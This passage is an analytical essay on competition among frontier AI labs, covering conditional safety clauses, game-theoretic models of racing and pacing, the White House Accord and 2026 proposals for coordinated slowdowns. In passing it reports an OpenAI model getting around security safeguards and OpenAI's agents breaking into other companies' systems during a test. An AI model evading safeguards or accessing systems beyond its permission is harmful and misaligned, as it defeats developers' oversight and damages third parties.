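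- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework still appears to be in force. In May, when announcing a separate document on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The announcement did not mention rivals, so it is weaker evidence that this clause is still in force.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than they may look, because a rival's weak safeguards do not automatically make OpenAI's unnecessary. If the rival's model can help with a biological weapon but is expensive and hard to use, a cheap and popular OpenAI model with the same weakness could still add a lot of risk. The condition on overall harm should then prevent the adjustment. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, when it has a commercial reason to find the extra risk small.

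Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is vaguer than OpenAI's. Google said that some measures benefit society much less unless every relevant developer takes them, so it might adopt the framework's protocols only if others adopted similar ones. For example, protecting a model from thieves achieves less if they can download an equally dangerous one elsewhere. Unlike OpenAI, Google did not promise to announce such a decision or to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

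Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) took a similar position. Meta would stop developing a model as too dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk. A rival's release could change that assessment even if Meta's model stayed the same, because a capability already available elsewhere is no longer unique.

All these policies concern safeguards, and none ties how much compute a company buys to how much its rivals buy. Anthropic could delay a training run under its commitments and still keep every chip it had ordered. The policies are evidence that labs expect to respond to each other, but they do not give the slope b for compute.

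### What matching does to a rival's incentives

A clause can match rivals *downward*, with a lab relaxing its safeguards when a rival does, or *upward*, with the lab improving them when a rival does. OpenAI's clause matches downward. Anthropic matches upward by promising to equal careful competitors and adopt their better safeguards. Google's statement could allow both, since Google might adopt a protocol once others had and drop it if they dropped it.

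Downward matching can discourage a race to the bottom, even though it seems to invite one. Shops that promise to match any lower price give their competitors less reason to cut prices, because a cut would win few customers. Similarly, a lab would gain little by skipping safeguards to get ahead if others immediately did the same.

Suppose two labs are both careful. A lab that skips safeguards alone gets four months ahead, which is worth 4 to it, but each lab that skips them creates a risk that costs both labs 3. If the other lab is certain to remain careful, skipping is worth 4 − 3, or 1, so a selfish lab would do it. If the other lab is certain to follow, neither gets ahead, and skipping costs 6. With a probability p that the other lab follows, skipping is worth

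(1 − p)·1 − p·6 = 1 − 7p

The lab remains careful as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other would follow.

The clause deters the first lab only if that lab cares about the risk. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, it gains 4 when nobody follows and loses nothing when somebody does. The other lab's response then only adds to the risk for everyone. OpenAI's clause is also a weak deterrent because OpenAI has said only that it *may* adjust, after an investigation that could take longer than the rival's advantage would last. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits the damage but leaves the rival with part of its advantage.

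Upward matching reduces the disadvantage of being careful first. If both labs in the example are skipping safeguards, one that adopts them alone falls four months behind and reduces its risk by only 3, so it loses 1. If the other lab is certain to follow, neither falls behind and the first lab gains 6. A rival that trusted Anthropic to match its safeguards would therefore have more reason to improve them. But Anthropic is certain to delay for this purpose only when every relevant competitor is already careful. When just one competitor improves, Anthropic promises only a significant effort, limited to measures that would not burden it more than the competitor.

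Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead gives rivals a different incentive. The promise lapses when they catch up, so a rival that wanted Anthropic to keep waiting would do better to look slow. But a lab that needs customers and investors can't easily look slow for long, so most of Anthropic's competitors would probably keep advertising their progress.

### Whether a conditional promise is still a promise

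Critics object that these clauses remove the commitment exactly when it matters. When a less careful rival is about to win, OpenAI may relax its requirements and Anthropic's promises to delay may not apply. The companies also decide for themselves whether the conditions hold.

When Anthropic dropped its earlier rule, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without thresholds at which development must stop, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's policy requires, encourages and merely permits, and concluded that it allows the chief executive to deploy models with even quite dangerous capabilities. If they are right, the competitor clause is only one of several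 ways around the policy's requirements.

The companies reply that an unconditional promise could make the world less safe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine in February 2026 that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A conditional promise may also be easier to believe. Anthropic rewrote its stricter policy after less than two and a half years, and a company that expects to abandon a rule under pressure may do better to state in advance what it would do. But Anthropic at least had to change the old policy in public, whereas the new one lets it carry on beside a careless rival without breaking or changing anything.

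The disagreement depends largely on how rivals would respond to a pause. Anthropic's argument is weak if rivals would slow down too, and stronger if they would ignore the pause or speed up. The policy contains no estimate of this response.

Amodei credits Anthropic with starting a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion, but it describes rivals moving toward Anthropic's practices. That makes the answer less obvious than the Responsible Scaling Policy suggests, since the policy is based on the assumption that rivals might not follow a pause.

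Both could be true if rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt and refuse ones that would set them back. A company can publish a risk report or let an outsider test its models without losing much ground, whereas a pause might cost it months of revenue. Similarly, Anthropic promises to adopt competitors' better safeguards only when their cost is comparable or lower. Evidence that labs copy each other's safety reports is therefore a poor guide to whether they would copy a pause.

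### What the White House Accord requires

Promises that depend on rivals would matter less if every lab had to follow the same rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like a step in that direction. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

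*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

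Zuckerberg presented the accord as something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements and doesn't rule out later laws. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

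The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

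None of these commitments limits how much compute a company buys, how much of it goes to research, how capable its models become or when it releases them. A lab could double its research compute and still meet every deadline. The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which supply much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, or any Chinese developer. Amodei has separately called for legislation that would set the pace of development for all frontier labs.

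The accord could still affect how labs respond to one another, because its audits might produce the evidence that Anthropic's commitments require. If outside auditors showed that every competitor close to a highly capable model could contain its risks, Anthropic would have to match them or delay. But the accord's auditors report to each company's board, so rivals would learn the results only if the companies shared them.

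## What happens if one lab slows down alone

Suppose three labs each spend 100 on research and follow the rule

x = a + b·(average of the other two)

If b is 0.5, a must be 50, because 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. One lab then cuts its spending to 50 and keeps it there. The other two labs each face average rival spending of 75, so each wants to spend 87.5. Each then finds that the other has cut back too, so both keep cutting by smaller amounts until they settle at 83.3.

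| Slope b | Each rival's spending | Total (300 before the cut) | First lab's share of the total (33% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (matching) | 83.3 | 216.7 | 23% |
| 0 (independent plans) | 100 | 250 | 20% |
| −0.5 (offsetting) | 110 | 270 | 19% |

In this example, when one lab slows down alone, the total falls in all three cases, and it falls most when the labs match each other. The example doesn't support the common argument that rivalry makes it useless for one lab to slow down. Rivals would cancel the whole cut only if b were −2, and even the earlier capacity model, extended to three companies, gives a b of −1.

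The first lab does lose ground in every case, which is the main worry of many critics of unilateral restraint. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post.) Total spending can fall while the danger rises. Suppose the first lab is careful enough that each dollar of its research is only a third as dangerous as a rival's. Its cut of 50 then removes as much danger as a cut of 16.7 in rival spending would. If b is −0.5, the rivals add 20, so the danger rises. If b is zero or positive, the danger falls.

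According to Axios, US labs and policymakers also fear that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. This fear fits poorly with the claim that other US labs would carry on regardless, because the best US models would then stay about as far ahead of China's as before, unless the lab that slowed down had been well in front. China would gain most if the other US labs slowed down too, which is also when restraint would reduce US research the most.

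### Matching increases but not cuts

The rule in the example treats cuts and increases alike, but labs may not. A lab risks losing customers if it ignores a rival's expansion, whereas ignoring a rival's cut puts it further ahead. Long contracts also make it easier to add compute than to reduce it. I know of no study that has tested whether AI labs match increases but not cuts, so what follows is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

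If the rivals match increases with a slope of 0.5 but ignore cuts, the total after the first lab's cut is 250, the same as with independent plans. The first lab's cut still lowers the total, but without the extra reduction that matching would have brought.

The bigger problem could come when the first lab raises its spending back to 100. If its rivals treated this as a new expansion, each would raise its own spending to 116.7, and the total would reach 333.3, more than before the pause. This is an extreme case, because rivals would probably remember that 100 was the first lab's normal level. Still, a lab planning a temporary pause should probably say in advance what level it will return to.

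Labs might also match a rival's cuts more readily than its increases. A lab racing reluctantly may welcome a reason to slow down, and it can lower its research share much faster than it can build a data center.

Rivals also have to believe the cut is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as lab employees, and called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The essay left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies, which would let them slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

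### Where the chips, customers and staff go

A lab that pauses by giving up its chips may hand them to its competitors. If Anthropic gave up Colossus 1, for example, xAI could use it for its own training.

Suppose the first lab uses 10% of the world's AI compute, rival frontier labs use 35%, and everyone else uses 55%. If the chips it gives up are split among the other users in proportion to their current compute, rival labs get 35/90, or 39%, of them. If the first lab cuts 50 units of compute, the frontier labs' total falls by only about 31. If rival labs outbid everyone else for all the chips, the total does not fall at all. Total research would still fall if the first lab had used those chips only for research and its rivals used some of them to serve customers.

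The lab can avoid this by keeping its chips, but using them to serve customers has mixed effects on its rivals. If the lab wins customers from its rivals, the rivals earn less but have more chips free for research. If it loses customers to them because its models are aging, those customers help pay for the rivals' research. Nobody has measured any of these effects for a lab that paused.

Staff can also move to rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, therefore proposes that a lab pausing its work should move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's criticism of a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA).

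### Whether a slower lab loses influence

Amodei's case for leading the race is that a leading lab can pull other companies toward safer practices. He adds in a footnote that a lab that is behind can also do this, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against Anthropic. He argues that if a lab can improve standards from second place, it can do so without racing for the lead, and that racing encourages other labs to race too.

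In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, makes a similar objection to a plan that Alexander wants to keep available. Under that plan, careful labs would build powerful AI as fast as they could, then use their lead to make it safer before less careful companies caught up. Buterin argues that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic plan to build powerful AI before the bad guys do.

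A lab's restraint backfires if its loss of influence makes its rivals' research more dangerous by enough to outweigh the benefit of its own cut. Suppose b is zero, so the two rivals still spend 200 between them after the first lab cuts its spending by 50. If all research is equally dangerous, the rivals' research would have to become 25% more dangerous to cancel the benefit. If the lab's own research is only a third as dangerous as theirs, an increase of about 8% would be enough. The case for staying in front is therefore strongest for a lab that is much more careful than its rivals and has a lot of influence over them.

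A lab that falls far behind may also be unable to study the most dangerous models, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for no longer promising to pause alone. But in his September essay, Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, a lab could do useful safety research for some time without training a new model.

### Gan's model of the race

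Gan quantifies the effects of restraint by one lab and of a common rule, using a model of three identical labs during a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for research, puts another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest for customers. When all three labs put 50% into research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out every lab's stake.

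In the model, slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each dangerous level. The *value of a month*, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of development. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. At a 50% research share, V is 0.083.

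Now suppose one of N labs considers taking a month longer. It gains only V/N, because the other labs' research is as dangerous as before. It also pays two costs:

- Its earnings arrive a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r, of 0.25%.
- Its chance of winning the commercial prize falls, which costs it κ(N−1)π/N.

Here κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% when all three are level. The other symbol, π, is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which Gan sets at one half. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

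V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. The contest accounts for 7.5 points. Another 0.5 points come from a lab ignoring how much safer its delay makes its two rivals, and the last 0.25 points are ordinary discounting.

A common rule delays every lab together, so the industry gets the full benefit, V, and no lab falls behind the others. A month's delay is then worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%. The best common rule in the model cuts research to 0.06% of compute, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

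The next table compares these rules with restraint by one lab.

| Research share of the lab or labs that slow down | Rivals' research share if one lab slows | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab nearly stops, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has likewise argued that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

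Most of the fall in risk comes from the first lab's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula for adding up the labs' hazards would give a risk of about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four percentage points. Their smaller research share delays them by only about two months, because their compute keeps doubling every six months.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

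When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down too. But a head start improves a lab's chances most when they are near 50%, so a rival whose chances rise from 33% toward 50% also has a reason to speed up.

For a small cut by one of several equal labs, the first effect is stronger if

prize / each lab's other stake > N(N−2)

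If the ratio is smaller than the right-hand side, the rivals speed up. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the other lab always slows down. It rises to 3 with three labs and 15 with five, so rivals are more likely to respond to a small cut by speeding up when there are more labs.

Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals ignore a very small cut. But when one lab nearly stops, the V its rivals require before accepting another month's delay falls from 8.3% to roughly 7.5%.

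*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that labs can prefer to race even when the winner expects to lose. In its model, a catastrophe harms every lab equally, whichever lab causes it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening whoever deploys first and would mean a loss of 100 for each lab, while the winner gets a prize of 20. Deploying first is worth 20 − 50, or −30, and coming second is worth −50, so each lab wants to be first. Doubling the losses from a catastrophe would lower both values by 50, leaving the difference at 20.

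The two models differ on whether one lab can make the world safer by slowing down. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds its own danger, so removing one lab's contribution helps. In the other model, if one lab holds back, a rival takes the prize and creates the same danger. Well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment in this second model because it makes deployment more costly for the lab that deploys.

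### Why the model cannot show that labs race

Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, then sets κ, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes them choose 50%, rather than estimating it from anything labs have done. The 7.5 points that the contest contributes are what remains of the 8.3% after subtracting the other 0.75. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race, or that they race for commercial leadership.

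The results are sensitive to this choice. If the contest were half as strong, labs would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

A lab might also spend half its compute on research because it thinks the danger is small. In Gan's model, when the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the neglect of rivals' safety are enough to make labs spend more than half their compute on research, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the model's figure should be higher because it is for a full-speed takeoff. If labs believed the survey estimates and there were no contest, they would be following independent plans.

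Gan also reports a lower-risk version, in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lowers this to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. Racing labs then accept another month's delay if it cuts the hazard by 1.7%, about seven times the cut required under a common rule (33 times in the main case). Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap (91% in the main case), but removing it after labs already count the danger to their rivals closes only 20% (39% in the main case). The lower-risk results do not include restraint by one lab. If rivals ignored that lab's restraint, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 19%, using the same formula as before.

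Gan acknowledges other limits. In the model, labs cannot change their research shares as the race goes on, they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, and their safety shares are fixed. Each lab also has its own growing supply of compute, so a lab that slows down never frees chips for its rivals. Because the labs are identical, the model cannot show what happens when the most careful one slows down.

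In the model, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it audits safety but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Labs would slow to the common rule's pace on their own only if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

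### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is now slowing down slightly on its own. It has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that over 100 of its staff are moving to safety work.

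Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a lab can lose much of its lead through such a delay while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes.

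Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that if this practice lasted throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although the company had been public for less than two weeks and other news may have moved the price.

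Later the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This could be an early sign of one lab matching another. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards, so both companies may be responding to the same worries.

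Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Irving instead proposes that a lab resume training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This would limit what the lab could lose, but the lab would have to judge whether its rivals had slowed down, and why. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. Also, if rivals respond only to large cuts, as in Gan's main case, a lab that tried a brief pause might wrongly conclude that nobody would follow a longer one.

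## What happens if the labs agree to slow down together

A lab that slows down alone has to guess what its rivals will do. An agreement would reduce this guesswork, because each lab would hold back only if the others did. In Gan's model, a rule that binds all three labs lowers the risk of catastrophe to 6%, compared with 57% when one lab nearly stops. But the model starts with the rule already in place, while real labs or governments would have to negotiate it, check compliance and keep it in force. In the second half of 2026, the leading US labs moved from asking for the option of a slowdown to arguing about how to measure one.

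### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic made the first proposal on June 4, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists Anthropic's conditions. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check on one another, and they would need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter in 2023 asking every lab to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

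The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that would have outsiders test the largest models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones. That law would restrict the release of finished models, but labs could keep racing to build the next ones.

On July 28, employees of several labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that they attributed the labs' reluctance to act alone to "intense competitive pressure". This suggests that many people inside the labs believe they are racing, although the explanation is also convenient. Critics quickly objected that the industry was asking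 the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter.

akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's signatures online in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and only 18 from all other companies combined, including SpaceXAI.

In January, Amodei argued that a slowdown was practically impossible because autocracies would keep going (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). By September 12, he had changed his mind, partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems during a test. Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps he proposed, which was to admit outside evaluators. Altman and Musk responded favorably. In November,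 Amodei added speed limits to a list of principles for legislation but still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI's proposal came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who in November suggested industry-wide limits on AI models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that labs should agree on how far AI may surpass people and put safeguards in place before each step up. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

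| Proposal | What it would limit | Whether it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Frontier development | Yes, other frontier labs must verifiably stop too |
| Amodei, June | The release of models that fail safety tests | Yes, it needs a law |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet | Yes, governments must help build the tools |
| Amodei, September, step 1 | Nothing directly; evaluators check safety practices | No |
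| Amodei, September, step 2 | The rate of unchecked AI progress in democracies | Yes, it needs other labs and government support |
| Amodei, September, step 3 | Whatever democratic and authoritarian governments can agree on | Yes, it needs foreign governments |
| Altman and Brockman, November | How far AI may surpass people | Yes, every frontier lab should accept it |

### What to measure

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time models began solving open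 mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough.

Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and two objections. The first is that each lab measures loss on its own code, so the labs' results are not comparable. A lab close to the limit could also make its model appear further from it by testing on code that is harder to predict. An outside body could fix this by keeping one secret test for all the labs.

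Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that labs measure perplexity after pretraining, but models can improve a great deal in later stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Labs that reached a limit on pretraining would probably put more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

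*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions other possible measures, such as capability thresholds and the split of a lab's compute between serving customers and developing new systems. A limit on the share used for research would cover every stage of training, but evaluators would have to decide what counts as research. For example, a model answering customers' questions may also be producing training data for its successor.

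### When two firms would keep to a slowdown

Even with a good measure, each lab may be tempted to break the agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold. It may then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

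Fudenberg and Koh compare a *racing* strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a *pacing* strategy. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance alongside it. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is so far behind that they prefer to race. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader slows down immediately, slows down after racing a little further, or never slows down.

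Suppose racing makes a firm's own profits grow by 60% a year and its rival's shrink by 40%, and safety advances at half the speed of racing. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year. If both slow down to keep pace with safety, each firm's profits grow by 10%, so they gain only 10 percentage points of growth by racing together. But if only one firm slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing, that firm gives up 30 points, because it loses half of its own 60%.

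If the danger above the threshold is constant, these two figures separate three regions of risk:

- If the chance of disaster is below 10% a year, only racing is stable. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing.
- Between 10% and 30%, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm races if it expects the other always to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
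- Above 30%, pacing is stable, but racing at all times is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α, where α is the growth a firm gets from its own racing and β is the growth it loses to its rival's racing.

An agreement can do the most in the middle region, where the firms may be stuck in a race that both would like to leave. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down first. Below the lower boundary, a promise to pace would not hold. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so the public could want a slowdown long before they did. Labs may also disagree about the danger.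 If one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%, the less worried one has no commercial reason to keep its promise.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the boundaries in the example would fall to 4% and 12%.

An agreement can also come too late. If the chance of disaster is 20% a year and the firms discount future profits by 30% a year, two evenly matched firms would stop for up to about 19 months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would rather accept the risk and race.

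### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see immediately what the other is doing. In practice, labs usually see each other's models only after release, so a lab that breaks an agreement can get ahead before anyone responds. If it races for a year while its rival keeps to half speed, it gains a lead equal to six months of racing, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

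An agreement can survive much longer delays when the danger is greater. With the numbers above and a 20% chance of disaster, the firms would still pace if each saw the other's progress nearly three years late. With a 12% chance, they would pace only if the delay were about six months or less. Above the upper boundary, they can keep pacing however long the delay.

Evaluators inside a lab could shorten the delay, but only if they tell the other labs what they find, which the White House Accord does not require.

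*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines how the speed of monitoring and firms' beliefs about each other's rationality affect a race. In that model, a firm that stops can never start again. Real labs can resume after a pause, so the pacing model is closer to their situation. The pacing model is still very simple, since it has only two firms, both know exactly how dangerous AI is, and safety advances at the same speed whatever they do.

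### What the reason for scaling means for an agreement

Suppose two labs each spend 100 on research and agree to cut that to 60. The table shows how much each lab would want to spend if it expected the other to keep to the agreement.

| Why the labs spend 100 | Preferred spending when the rival spends 60 | Temptation to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (b = 0.5) | 80 | 20 |
| Independent plans (b = 0) | 100 | 40 |
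| Offsetting (b = −0.5) | 120 | 60 |

Labs that match each other are the easiest to hold to an agreement, because each wants to scale less when the other does. But matching alone does not remove the temptation to cheat. The labs must also expect cheating to restart the race, so they need to be able to see each other's cuts. They could cut in small steps and check each other after each one, which would limit how much a lab could lose if another cheated. However, in Gan's main case rivals ignore very small cuts, so the first steps might have to be fairly large.

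An agreement can benefit both labs even when the slope is zero. In the earlier contest for a $100 million prize, two equal labs spend $25 million each and barely react to small changes in each other's spending. If both cut to $5 million, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and its expected gain would rise from $25 million to $45 million. A lab that cheated could raise its expected gain to about $60 million once, but if the agreement then collapsed, it would expect only $25 million from each later contest. A lab that expected many more contests would therefore keep to the agreement.

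Labs with independent plans would save nothing this way, because their rivals don't affect how much they spend. They might still sign, since each is safer when the others slow down, but each would want to go straight back to 100. An agreement would need to change what each lab earns from its own research, for example by making the lab liable for accidents, or a law would have to impose the limit.

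If common shocks or shortages set the pace, governments could slow every lab by restricting finance, chips or electricity, whether or not the labs trusted one another. But this method is blunt, because the five leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. Even if the total stopped growing, they could roughly double their share by outbidding everyone else. A shock can also make an agreement look more effective than it is. Labs that signed one just as investors cut funding might slow down together, then speed up again when the funding returned.

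### Chips the labs have already ordered

Anthropic would still owe most of the money for the compute it has ordered even if every lab stopped training new models. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by limiting research compute instead of total compute. A lab that cut research from 50% to 10% of its compute would have 80% more compute for customers.

If all the labs did this at once, though, the price of using AI would fall. If it fell by more than about 44%, they would earn less from customers than before, despite serving 80% more. A fall that large seems unlikely to me while demand exceeds supply. I worry more that the labs signed these contracts expecting better models to bring in more revenue each year. A long slowdown would delay those models, but the labs would still have to make their payments on schedule.

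Pausing construction would be easier to check, since it is hard to hide a data center that needs as much electricity as a city. But the pause would have little effect at first, because chips ordered years ago would keep arriving at finished sites.

A pause in research alone would take effect much sooner, but research compute could jump when the pause ends. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025. If it grew that much again during a one-year pause, OpenAI would restart research with four times as much. To hold its research compute steady instead, OpenAI would have to cut the share of its computing power used for research from, say, 50% to 12.5% over the year. An agreement on research therefore needs a rule for how quickly labs may speed up afterward.

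### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Experts cited by Nolan say labs want a neutral, government-backed body to confirm that a slowdown is real. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would see internal models, logs and messages. Leicht also suggests government agencies or inspections by rival labs. Singer cautions that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

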